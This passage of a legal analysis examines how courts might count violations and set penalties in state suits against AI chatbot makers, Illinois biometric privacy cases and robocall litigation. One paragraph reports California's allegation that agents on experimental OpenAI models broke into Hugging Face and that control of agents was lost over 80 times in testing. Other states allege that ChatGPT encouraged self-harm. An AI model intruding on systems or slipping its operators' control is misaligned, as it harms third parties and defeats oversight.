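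The unit therefore matters most for correlated failures that last long enough to reach the same people repeatedly. A disclosure can easily stay missing for months if nobody complains, and users may not know that the law entitles them to it.

Charging by the day or capping the total makes the penalty predictable, but largely ignores the number of failures. The second scenario has a thousand times as many failures as the first, yet the penalty is the same. Under Idaho's cap, the company in the second scenario pays half a cent per failing conversation. It would have a reason to avoid the first few hundred violations, but very little financial reason under this law to prevent the next hundred million. Counting people works better here because it distinguishes a fault that reached everyone from one that reached 2,000 users.

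Under SB 243, each user must prove an injury, so there could be far fewer successful claims than people affected. If one affected user in a hundred could prove an injury, the total in the second scenario would be $20 million counted per person, or $1 billion counting every conversation those users had.

### Could federal law override the state penalties?

Congress could preempt, or override, state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on such laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. When Kansas announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2026, its attorney general, Kris Kobach, complained that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while citizens suffered harm. He said states had a responsibility to act without delay, according to *OpenAI faces suits for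 harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the penalties stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

A federal law that banned only state rules specifically about AI could remove the penalties in SB 243 or the Idaho law. It might leave general consumer-protection statutes in place, because those apply to chatbots just as they do to used cars. AI companies would then still face large penalties, since the general statutes often set higher sums per violation than the chatbot laws do.

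### The sums that states have requested

Attorneys general have relied mainly on these general statutes in their first cases. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. Florida sued OpenAI in June, followed by eight more states on October 14, Texas on October 23, and California in November. The table gives the amounts states have requested or, for California and Kentucky, the statutory maximum.

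| State | Defendant | Sum per violation | Violations needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | OpenAI | $50,000 | 20,000 |
| Iowa | OpenAI | Up to $40,000 | 25,000 |
| Florida | OpenAI | Up to $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Texas | OpenAI | Up to $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Idaho | OpenAI | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| California | OpenAI | Up to $2,500 | 400,000 |
| Kentucky | Character.AI | Up to $2,000 | 500,000 |

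The figures for Nebraska, Iowa and Idaho come from Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The October group also included Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas and Montana, whose consumer-protection statutes generally allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and West Virginia, whose statute allows up to $5,000.

The October complaints make much the same accusations. OpenAI allegedly told the public that ChatGPT was safe while it was encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. But Nebraska is asking for ten times as much per violation as Idaho. The difference comes from each state's existing statutes and probably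 has little to do with how badly OpenAI treated people in either place.

Nebraska's $50,000 penalty applies to claims under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which requires online services to protect minors. The state has about 0.6 percent of the US population. If its residents sent a proportional share of American ChatGPT prompts in mid-2025, they sent about two million a day. If each faulty prompt were a violation, a fault in one prompt out of a thousand would have led to $1 billion in penalties in about ten days. But the complaint concerns issues such as identifying users' ages, parental controls and potentially harmful features. A court could more easily count missing protections or affected children than prompts. Three missing protections would cost $150,000, while 20,000 affected children would cost $1 billion.

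Iowa's petition points to harms to older residents to trigger enhanced penalties, according to Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC*, published by the privacy association IAPP. To apply a higher penalty for each older person, a court would need to know how many affected users were old enough to qualify, but many people use ChatGPT without giving reliable information about their age. Iowa also wants OpenAI to delete the data it has obtained from state residents. The stored conversations could be the best evidence of the number of violations, so the state would presumably want to count them before the data is deleted.

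Idaho's new chatbot law caps penalties at $500,000, but the cap covers only violations of that law. The state is already suing for $5,000 per violation without relying on that law, and at that rate 100 violations come to $500,000. Once the chatbot law takes effect, the attorney general may still be able to avoid the cap by bringing a consumer-protection case over the same conduct, unless a court decides that the more specific law controls.

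Texas made a similar choice when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its deceptive trade practices laws (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The maximum penalty under those laws is $10,000, one-eighth of the minimum for an uncurable violation of the Texas AI law. Texas may have chosen them because the AI law's ban on encouraging self-harm requires proof that the defendant aimed at that result, which is much harder to show than that a company misled customers about safety.

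### What Florida and California could count

The Florida Attorney General asked for "up to $10,000 per violation" for willful violations of the state's consumer-protection act. The request did not define a violation. The penalty statute, which the complaint quotes, applies to anyone who willfully uses an unlawful "method, act, or practice." The statute treats conduct as willful if the defendant knew or should have known that it was unfair or deceptive. This standard is easier to meet than knowledge or recklessness, so a company could owe the penalty for a fault it should have found but didn't.

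OpenAI could argue that the statute's penalty applies once per practice. The complaint lists ten practices in its first claim, including failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, releasing it without adequate safety testing and giving it features that promote compulsive use. At $10,000 each, the maximum would be $100,000. This count would also be open to dispute, because the complaint lists a lack of adequate age verification and a lack of any age verification separately. It also repeats the list under a second claim, for unconscionable practices, which might double the total.

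Florida could reply that the statute also refers to an "act," and that providing a dangerous product to each person is a separate act. Under that reading, if a million Floridians used ChatGPT, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Both readings are plausible from the words alone. The first produces a penalty that is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so a court has some reason to resist it. The second produces a penalty so large that a court might well look for something in between, as the trial judge did with Overstock's web pages.

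Besides civil penalties, Florida is seeking damages, including triple and punitive damages, and orders that would change how ChatGPT works. In September 2026 it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI more than a penalty and would not depend on a count of violations.

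California's case is unusual because it is mainly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, rather than conversations with users. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

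The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would carry a maximum of $200,000. Counting each agent as a violation would raise the maximum only to $2.5 million for 1,000 agents, which is still a tiny sum for a company accused of endangering the public.

But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards. Under *Jayhill*, the number of violations could then depend on how many Californians received the misleading statements. A million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. The state would have to show who saw the statements, and *Olson* suggests that a court would not assume that everyone who could have read a blog post did so. Misleading a million people could therefore cost a thousand times as much as losing control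 of 1,000 agents. A per-violation penalty works badly when one event does a great deal of damage, because the total depends on the number of violations, and judges can raise the penalty for a serious violation only up to the $2,500 maximum.

### How each accusation affects the count

Arizona's complaint, as Zweifel-Keegan summarizes it, makes several kinds of accusation that also appear in the other states' cases. The unit for counting violations would probably differ among them.

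One concerns false statements about safety, including ChatGPT's age rating in app stores. The statements are the same for everyone, as with the *Reader's Digest* mailings. The number of violations could be very large, but the state would have to account for users who never looked at the rating.

Arizona also accuses OpenAI of offering "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. The conversation is a natural unit for counting these violations, but the advice varies, so the state would probably have to estimate the count from a sample. If a reviewer found unlawful advice in 2 percent of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the estimate for 50 million conversations would be one million violations, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 137,000. At $10,000 per violation, that margin would amount to about $1.4 billion in penalties.

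Violations are harder to count when the accusation is about design. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT is addictive and that OpenAI released it without adequate age checks or testing. Each affected user might count as a violation, but OpenAI could argue that it made only one design and so committed only one violation. Counting each day as a violation is a possible compromise, although two years of the same design would produce only about 730 violations, or $7.3 million at $10,000 each.

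Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence that the states now share, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, as limited. Examples can prove that ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous replies, but not how often. California lost part of its award in *Johnson & Johnson* because it lacked such proof. Counting users would require less evidence than counting conversations, but still more than a few tragic cases.

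### No ruling yet on the number

The reported court activity so far has not settled what counts as one violation. A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), a ruling about which court should hear the case. Florida had based one claim on violations of a federal children's privacy law, but it stressed in its complaint that it was using them only as evidence of unfair practices under state law.

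In response to the October suits, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's parental controls and break reminders and acknowledged that no system is perfect, Radar Digital reported. Such safeguards could affect the sum per violation where a judge has discretion, and the date OpenAI introduced each one could mark the end of some violations, but they don't determine what to count as a violation.

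If the cases get that far, OpenAI will probably argue that one product decision is one violation, as the employer did in *Universal C.I.T.* The states can answer that consumer-protection laws are meant to protect each consumer, and they may cite *Jayhill*, although it is binding only in California. The states' argument seems stronger for false statements to users than for inadequate testing, because the testing happened once for each model, before anyone used it.

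Courts may count violations differently. The attorneys general are suing separately because they hope to try their cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan. OpenAI would owe at most $100,000 if Florida's court counted ten practices, but up to $20 billion for much the same conduct if Iowa's counted 500,000 users. Each state can also penalize OpenAI for misleading its own residents, so a single nationwide claim about safety may produce a separate penalty in every state that sues. OpenAI could also settle, as Meta did in August 2026 over similar claims about social media, and then no court would need to decide what to count as a violation.

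## Biometric privacy: damages per scan and per person

No court has yet had to count a chatbot's violations, but Illinois courts have spent years on a similar question about fingerprint and face scans. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) lets people sue companies that take their fingerprints, face scans, voiceprints or similar data without consent. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a new claim arises with every scan. The legislature responded in 2024 by allowing only one recovery for most repeated scans of the same person.

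### What the law requires

Under BIPA, a company that holds biometric data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also protect the data with reasonable care and may disclose them only in limited circumstances. The most familiar example of a device that collects such data is a time clock that reads employees' fingerprints, as Duffy, Ortiz and Moore note in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026).

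A person who wins a BIPA suit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are greater, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the statute is itself an injury, so plaintiffs don't have to prove any further harm. That makes BIPA easier to sue under than California's SB 243, which requires a chatbot user to show an injury.

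BIPA violations tend to occur together. An employer that installs a fingerprint clock without preparing a consent form has usually omitted the form for every worker. The clock may also record who scanned and when, which makes the violations easy to count.

### A claim with every scan

Latrina Cothron had worked for White Castle, a hamburger chain, since 2004. The company required her to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use its computers, and an outside vendor checked the scans. She alleged that White Castle did not get her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect.

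The question of how to count violations first arose in a dispute over a filing deadline. White Castle argued that Cothron's claim arose with her first scan under the new law, in 2008, which would have made her 2018 lawsuit too late. She replied that each scan gave her a new claim, so at least her recent claims were on time. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, certified the question, asking the state's highest court to decide whether, under state law, a claim arises each time a company scans or transmits someone's biometric data without consent, or only the first time.

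On February 17, 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that a claim arises each time a company collects or discloses a person's biometric data in violation of BIPA. The act forbids a company to "collect" or "capture" biometric data without consent, and the majority gave those words their ordinary meaning. White Castle's system needed a new fingerprint at each login to compare with the one on file, so it captured one each time. It also disclosed the data each time it sent a scan to the vendor.

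White Castle had argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, and that disclosure happens only when a new party obtains it, according to Midpage's case summary, *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023). The three dissenters largely agreed. Justice David Overstreet wrote that later scans gave the company nothing new. He also thought that the majority's rule would reward plaintiffs for waiting while their claims piled up, and that the legislature could not have intended the resulting damages.

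The majority seems to have read the statute's verbs more accurately, but the dissent seems to have described the harm better. The main danger is that someone else keeps a copy of a fingerprint, which its owner can't change, and the five-hundredth scan adds little to that danger. But if the law recognized only the first scan, a company could have kept scanning the same worker without consent for decades once the deadline for suing over that scan had passed. The problem came from using one rule to decide both whether a person may still sue and how much she can recover.

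White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion if Cothron sued on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former employees. That is about $1.8 million per employee, equivalent to roughly 360 scans at $5,000 per scan or 1,800 at $1,000. An employee who scanned twice a day, 250 days a year, would reach 360 scans in under nine months.

The majority acknowledged the possibility of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). JD Supra's *BIPA Cases* reports that the court saw no sign that legislators wanted to authorize awards that would financially destroy a business. The court also described damages under BIPA as discretionary, since the statute provides that a winning plaintiff "may" recover them. A trial judge could therefore award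 less than the per-scan sum multiplied by the number of scans.

That was an important concession, but BIPA, unlike California's false advertising statute, lists no factors for a judge to consider when setting the amount. A company with $17 billion at stake would have had little idea whether a judge might reduce the total by half or by 99.9 percent. White Castle asked the court to reconsider, but the same four justices refused in July 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court Refuses to Reconsider BIPA Ruling* (2023).

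### How a jury counted to 45,600

Truck drivers registered their fingerprints at automated gates to enter the Illinois rail yards of the railroad company BNSF, and one of them, Richard Rogers, brought a class action. The case was the first under BIPA to reach a jury verdict. In October 2022, the jurors found that BNSF had violated the law recklessly or intentionally 45,600 times. The judge multiplied that number by $5,000 and awarded $228 million.

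The number came from an estimate of how many drivers had registered their fingerprints, so the jury in effect counted each driver once. It did so four months before the *Cothron* decision. If the jury had counted every visit, and drivers had averaged ten visits each, the award would have been $2.28 billion.

*Cothron* ended up helping BNSF, though it could have made the company's position much worse. The trial judge concluded in June 2023 that, because damages were discretionary, he should not have applied the $5,000 automatically. He upheld the liability finding but vacated the award and ordered a new jury trial on the amount. The two sides settled before that trial for $75 million, which was a third of the original award and about $1,645 per driver before lawyers' fees.

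A second jury therefore never decided what damages to award for the 45,600 reckless violations. A decision would have been useful, since the first jury decided only the number of violations, not the damages.

### One recovery per person and method

The legislature amended BIPA in August 2024. Under the new text, reproduced in Wernick's *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person "using the same method of collection" commits a single violation, for which that person can get "at most, one recovery." A parallel clause covers repeated disclosures of the same data to the same recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a written release, which makes compliance cheaper.

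The new rule limits recoveries by a unit narrower than a person, though lawyers usually describe it as one recovery per person. Suppose a warehouse scans a worker's fingerprint at a time clock and her face at the entrance, and sends both to a payroll company and a security company. She could argue for two recoveries for collection, since the data and the methods differ, and four for disclosure, because each type of data went to two recipients. At $5,000 each, the total would be $30,000. The wording allows this argument, though courts may not accept all six recoveries.

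It also isn't clear how different two methods must be to count separately. If the warehouse replaces its fingerprint clock with a newer model, a court would probably treat the two as the same method. The question is harder if the worker starts scanning her finger on her own phone instead. AI products may raise this problem often, since a company could capture the same person's voice through a phone app, a smart speaker and a customer service line.

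The amendment doesn't expressly limit recoveries for some other breaches, and Duffy and colleagues mention failing to publish a policy on keeping and destroying data, profiting from the data, and failing to protect it. Not publishing a policy is one omission by the company, like failing to post terms of service, which New York penalizes by the day. But in Illinois, a plaintiff could argue that the omission was a separate violation for each person whose data the company held.

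### Clay and the lawsuits already under way

The legislature did not say whether the amendment applied to lawsuits filed before August 2024. The Seventh Circuit took up that question in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, which combined appeals from three cases against employers.

Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had made him scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times when entering and leaving its facilities. At $5,000 per scan, his claim was worth up to $7.5 million, compared with $5,000 if he could recover only once. John Gregg alleged at least 700 violations by his employer, or $3.5 million at the same rate. Brandon Willis had brought a class action with potential liability in the billions of dollars. In all three cases, the trial judges had ruled that the amendment did not apply.

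On April 1, 2026, a unanimous panel reversed them. When an Illinois statute doesn't specify timing, courts apply substantive changes only to future conduct but can apply procedural changes to pending cases. Illinois courts treat a change in remedies as procedural. The panel noted that the legislature had rewritten the section on damages but not the one on companies' duties. The new wording also focused on how much a person can recover.

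The workers objected that *Cothron* had made each scan a violation, so the amendment turned thousands of violations into one and wiped out millions of dollars that employers already owed. The panel answered that *Cothron* had decided only when claims arise, and had not considered what "violation" means for calculating damages. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, the panel concluded that the amendment left the number of violations unchanged but limited what a court could award for them.

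That is slightly awkward, because the amendment says a company that scans someone repeatedly "has committed a single violation," which, read literally, changes the count itself. The panel's other reason seems stronger. If judges could already decide how much to award, if anything, Clay never had a right to $7.5 million that the legislature could take away. The result also seems fair. Courts hesitate to apply a change in the law retroactively partly because people may have relied on the old version, and it is hard to believe that anyone agreed to finger scans because each one might bring $5,000 in damages.

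The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not the state's own courts. The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, as Hutchinson notes in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, and the state's courts could still disagree. The state's appellate courts had not addressed the question when Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, and they do not appear to have done so since. There also seems to have been no rehearing in *Clay* and no ruling from the Illinois Supreme Court.

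*Clay* may send some cases to state courts, which do not have to follow it. A federal court can generally hear an individual's claim under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and many class actions only if the total exceeds $5 million. A single worker limited to one $5,000 recovery falls far short of the first threshold, and a class seeking $1,000 each would need more than 5,000 members to meet the second. The panel noted that trial courts might have to reconsider whether they had jurisdiction. If a judge sent a case like Clay's to state court because it was too small, the plaintiff's lawyers could argue there that it was worth $7.5 million.

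Even so, lawyers expect the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). A claim's settlement value depends mostly on what might happen at trial, and one appeals court has now made the worst outcome much less likely.

### When there are millions of people

The amendment helps employers more than it helps companies with millions of users. At one recovery each, White Castle's 9,500 workers could have claimed between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, so the amendment would have removed more than 99 percent of the $17 billion. An employer has relatively few workers and scans them every day, so nearly all of its exposure comes from repeated scans. A consumer product may have so many users that one recovery each would still add up to an enormous sum.

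Apple's Photos app sorts pictures by the people in them, using a string of numbers that it computes from each face. In June 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, certified three classes of users who say this violates BIPA. The plaintiffs estimate that the classes could have as many as 6.5 million members. Even after the amendment and *Clay*, the potential damages ranged from $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). The Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification, as Young reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026).

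The parties agree that Apple did not give Illinois users notice or get their written consent for the feature. They dispute whether the numbers count as biometric data and whether Apple, or only the phone's owner, possesses them. Apple argued that it can't read the encrypted copies on its servers. In September 2026 Judge Rosenstengel rejected this as a complete defense, reasoning that Apple could still control data it was able to lock, move or delete. She also removed one of the three classes, whose claims rested only on cropped photographs of faces (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The $32.5 billion estimate came before that ruling and is probably too high now.

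Where a company stores biometric data can determine whether there are any violations to count. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that BIPA does not cover biometric data that stay on a user's device, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). An Illinois appellate court had reached a similar conclusion about Apple's optional face and fingerprint login, as the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023) notes. A face scan could therefore create no liability while it stays on a phone but $5,000 of liability once a copy reaches the company's servers. This gives companies a reason to keep such data on the device, which is also better for privacy. Developers of large chatbots have less freedom to do so because the chatbots mostly run on the developers' servers.

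In a separate case, an Illinois state judge certified a class in January 2026 of people who claim that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, violated BIPA (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*). Apple had roughly 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois during the relevant period. If each user recovered damages once, the total would be between $2.6 billion and $19.5 billion.

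This case began in 2019 and is in state court, so *Clay* does not bind the judge, and whether the amendment applies retroactively is still unsettled. If it did not apply and every voice command counted as a separate collection, 2.6 million people who each gave one command a day for a year would have 949 million claims. Even at the rate for negligent violations, the total would be $949 billion. A judge would almost certainly use the discretion described in *Cothron* to avoid an award that large, and the users would first have to prove that Siri captured voiceprints.

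### What companies have paid

Companies have paid much less than their theoretical exposure. In the largest BIPA settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to a class of about 6.9 million people over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs. The table compares this with BNSF's settlement and with White Castle's 2024 agreement to pay about $9.4 million. The exposure figures assume one recovery per person.

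| Company | People | Exposure at $1,000 each | Exposure at $5,000 each | Settlement | Settlement per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6.9 million | $6.9 billion | $34.5 billion | $650 million | $94 |
| BNSF | 45,600 | $45.6 million | $228 million | $75 million | $1,645 |
| White Castle | 9,500 | $9.5 million | $47.5 million | $9.4 million | $989 |

Facebook paid by far the most in total but the least per person. BNSF had already lost at trial, which explains some of the difference. White Castle had not lost at trial, yet it paid more than ten times as much per person as Facebook. Although White Castle had lost on the counting question, it paid almost exactly what one negligent violation per worker would have cost. The $17 billion estimate seems to have had little effect on the final amount.

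Settlements probably fall further below the statutory amount as the class grows. A company can pay $1,000 to each of 9,500 people and stay in business. Raising $6.9 billion would be much harder, and a judge would be less willing to order it, so the lawyers on both sides expect a discount. Three settlements are too few to prove this, and the cases differed in other ways, but a similar discount seems likely for a chatbot with millions of users.

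The average also understates what some people received. Usually only class members who file a claim get a share. In the Facebook case, about 1.6 million people filed claims and received at least $345 each, while more than five million got nothing. A low claim rate can make a settlement look respectable to claimants, but it does not change what the company pays.

Other technology companies settled for less. Google paid $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million, according to Judge David Hamilton's July 2026 opinion for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). The opinion is mainly about Clearview, which could not afford even those amounts.

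Clearview AI copied photographs from public websites, computed the geometry of each face, and let customers look up a stranger from a single picture. The plaintiffs' class included almost anyone whose face had appeared online, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. If ten million of those people lived in Illinois, damages for one negligent violation each would have totaled $10 billion. The plaintiffs valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, and a retired judge who mediated the talks attested that it could not pay even tens of millions.

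The plaintiffs therefore accepted a stake in the company instead of cash. The class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake, worth about $51.75 million, if Clearview sold itself or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the revenue Clearview had earned since the trial judge approved the deal. Members from Illinois would get ten shares of the money each, members from California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

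If everyone in the United States had belonged to the class and filed a claim, a single share would have been worth about seven cents, and an Illinois resident would have received about 71 cents before fees. The statute sets damages for the same violation at $1,000 or more. Few people file claims, so those who did would have received more, but the total could increase only if Clearview's value did.

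Two members of the class objected that this made the victims' compensation depend on the success of the business that had harmed them. The Seventh Circuit took the objection seriously but did not think it ruled out the settlement, since a trial might have left Clearview bankrupt and the class with little or nothing. But in July the court vacated the approval because every representative who had agreed to the deal lived in one of the favored states, so nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get one share.

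Clearview was close to judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay a judgment in full. Whether a court counts scans or people makes little practical difference to such a company, because either total is far more than it has. A small AI company with a popular chatbot could be in the same position, since a product can gain millions of users long before it makes much money.

### Texas, where only the state can sue

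Texas also requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data for commercial purposes, but only its attorney general can enforce that law. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed sum in Illinois. Texas had the statute for more than a decade before bringing its first case in 2022. In that case, against Facebook's parent company Meta, the state alleged that Facebook had captured Texans' biometric data billions of times.

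One billion violations at $25,000 each would total $25 trillion. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, to be paid over five years, which equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations. The settlement did not decide what counts as one violation, so the state did not have to justify the amount by counting violations.

In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about biometric data, location tracking and private browsing. Lawyers cite the settlement for its lessons about biometric data, including in Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision*. Dividing the total by a number of faces or voices would mean little, because it also covers the other claims.

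The two Facebook settlements are easier to compare because they concerned much the same photo-tagging feature. Texas obtained more than twice as much as the Illinois class, but it has about two and a half times as many residents. Meta paid roughly $45 per resident in Texas and $51 per resident in Illinois. These results were close even though the statutory amounts per violation, the plaintiffs and the procedures all differed. That could be a coincidence, or both sides may have been negotiating over what the feature was worth to the company, with the statutory sums serving mostly as a threat.

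Illinois class members who filed valid claims each got a check for several hundred dollars, while in Texas the money went to the state. Public enforcement avoids disputes over class certification and how to divide the fund, which undid the Clearview settlement. But it depends on an attorney general who wants to bring the case, and for many years Texas companies could break the biometric law with little risk. BIPA gave every worker who used a fingerprint clock a reason to sue, which is why Illinois has produced far more cases and why some companies have kept certain products out of the state.

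## Robocalls: fixed damages for every call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) treats each unlawful call as a separate violation, so there is no dispute like the one in Illinois, where lawyers argued for years over whether a second fingerprint scan was a second violation. The parties argue instead about whether people consented to the calls, who belongs to the class, and whether the caller broke the law knowingly.

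### Two remedies in one statute

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* sets out the TCPA's two private remedies in full. The plaintiffs used the first against ViSalus. It sets fixed damages of $500 for each call made without consent using certain automatic dialing equipment or "an artificial or prerecorded voice."

The second remedy protects people on the national Do-Not-Call registry from sales calls, including calls that a person dials. It applies only if the same company has called more than once within 12 months. The damages are "up to $500" per violation, so a jury can award less. A company has a defense if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures for preventing such calls. A chatbot law with a similar defense might protect a company that tested its product carefully but missed a fault.

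Under either remedy, a judge may triple the award if the violations were willful or knowing.

### What a dialer has in common with a chatbot

A robocaller records one message and uses software to play it to a list of phone numbers, so each additional call costs almost nothing. If the list includes people who never agreed to be called, the robocaller repeats the mistake with every one of them. In the ViSalus case, the Ninth Circuit observed that modern technology can trigger minimum damages for hundreds of thousands of calls "with the push of a button," Consumer Finance Monitor reports. A chatbot reaches people just as cheaply, and a single system prompt plays much the same role as the recorded message.

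Robocall systems and chatbots both keep records. A call log lists the number dialed, the time and whether the call went through. Since the call is the violation, the log comes close to proving how many violations occurred, provided nobody on the list consented. A chatbot's log can be just as complete but proves less by itself, because the violation usually depends on what the chatbot wrote.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a robocall interrupts someone who didn't ask for it, while people generally open a chatbot themselves. The $500 set for an unwanted call isn't obviously the right amount for a missing disclosure in a conversation the user started.

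### *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, from verdict to payment

Thomas Krakauer put his phone number on the Do-Not-Call registry in 2003. In 2009 a contractor, Satellite Systems Network, began calling him to sell Dish Network's satellite television service. He complained to Dish and later sued on behalf of everyone on the registry whom the contractor had called repeatedly between May 2010 and August 2011.

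The class was easy to assemble because the records showed when the contractor had called each number and whether the call went through. Dish argued that only the person who paid the phone bill could sue. The Fourth Circuit's *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.* (2019) rejected that limit because the statute protects any person who received the calls. The court also refused to make damages depend on the length of a call or on how irritated the recipient was.

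In 2017, a jury awarded $400 per call. The judge, Catherine Eagles, found the violations willful and tripled the amount to $1,200. The award covered 51,119 calls to 18,066 numbers, so the judgment came to $61,342,800, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Krakauer v. Dish Network L.L.C.* (2020).

A contractor placed the calls, and its contract with Dish described it as independent, but the Fourth Circuit based its decision on the control Dish actually had. In 2009 Dish had promised 46 state attorneys general that it would make its marketers obey the telemarketing laws, but it did nothing to monitor this contractor. Tripling the award required more than negligence. Dish had ignored repeated warnings, and the trial judge called its professed ignorance willful. A business that hires an AI calling service could face the same argument if it receives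 complaints and never checks what the service is doing.

Dish paid the judgment in full, about $62.6 million with interest. The lawyers received a third of the judgment, or $20.4 million, the same amount as the award before the judge tripled it. After other costs, $41.6 million remained for the class, or $812.99 per call. In February 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina ordered payments of $30.8 million to about 13,200 people.

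Roughly 11,200 class members did not have to file a claim because the records already identified them. Of the roughly 7,000 who did, only 1,958 submitted valid claims, or about 28 percent, which is close to the rate in the Facebook face-scan settlement. A chatbot company that knows who its users are could presumably pay most of them without a claim form, which would get more of the money to the people it wronged.

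Even with automatic payment, about $22.5 million was still undistributed by August 2023, according to a later order from the same U.S. District Court. That suggests class members had collected only about $19 million of the $41.6 million. Some people probably never cashed their checks or returned the tax form required for full payment.

| Recipient | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Class lawyers, in fees | $20.4 million |
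| Class members | $19 million |
| Nonprofits and a fund for state attorneys general | $17 million |
| Dish | $6 million |
| Litigation and administration | $1.1 million |

Dish had asked for all the unclaimed money back. Judge Eagles refused in 2020, reasoning that the plaintiffs had proved their case for every call, whether or not the recipient later filed a claim. She thought the best deterrent was a serious threat to the company's profits. Under a 2023 settlement, Dish got $6 million for dropping an appeal, and in 2024 the U.S. District Court set the final division of the rest among organizations that work on consumer protection and related causes.

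Dish's net cost was therefore about $56.6 million, or $1,107 per call. That cost matters more for deterrence than the $19 million that reached the class. But the money was not finally divided until about 13 years after the calls, and a manager deciding whether to supervise a contractor may not look that far ahead.

### Federal fines and what the government collects

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calls its fines forfeitures. It proposes an amount in a notice, lets the target respond, and then issues a final order. For intentional violations of the automated-call rules, the TCPA allows an extra penalty of up to $10,000.

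The FCC's largest fine in 2023 was $299,997,000, against a group of companies and individuals known as Sumco Panama. It fined Thomas Dorsher and his companies $116,156,250 the same year, according to Commsrisk's *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, a critical article in the telecommunications trade press. It also fined two political operatives, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, $5,134,500 for 1,141 calls to mobile phones, or $4,500 per call, nine times what a recipient could ordinarily recover. At that rate, the Sumco fine would cover only 66,666 calls, which suggests that the FCC charged for calls it had verified rather than for the whole campaign.

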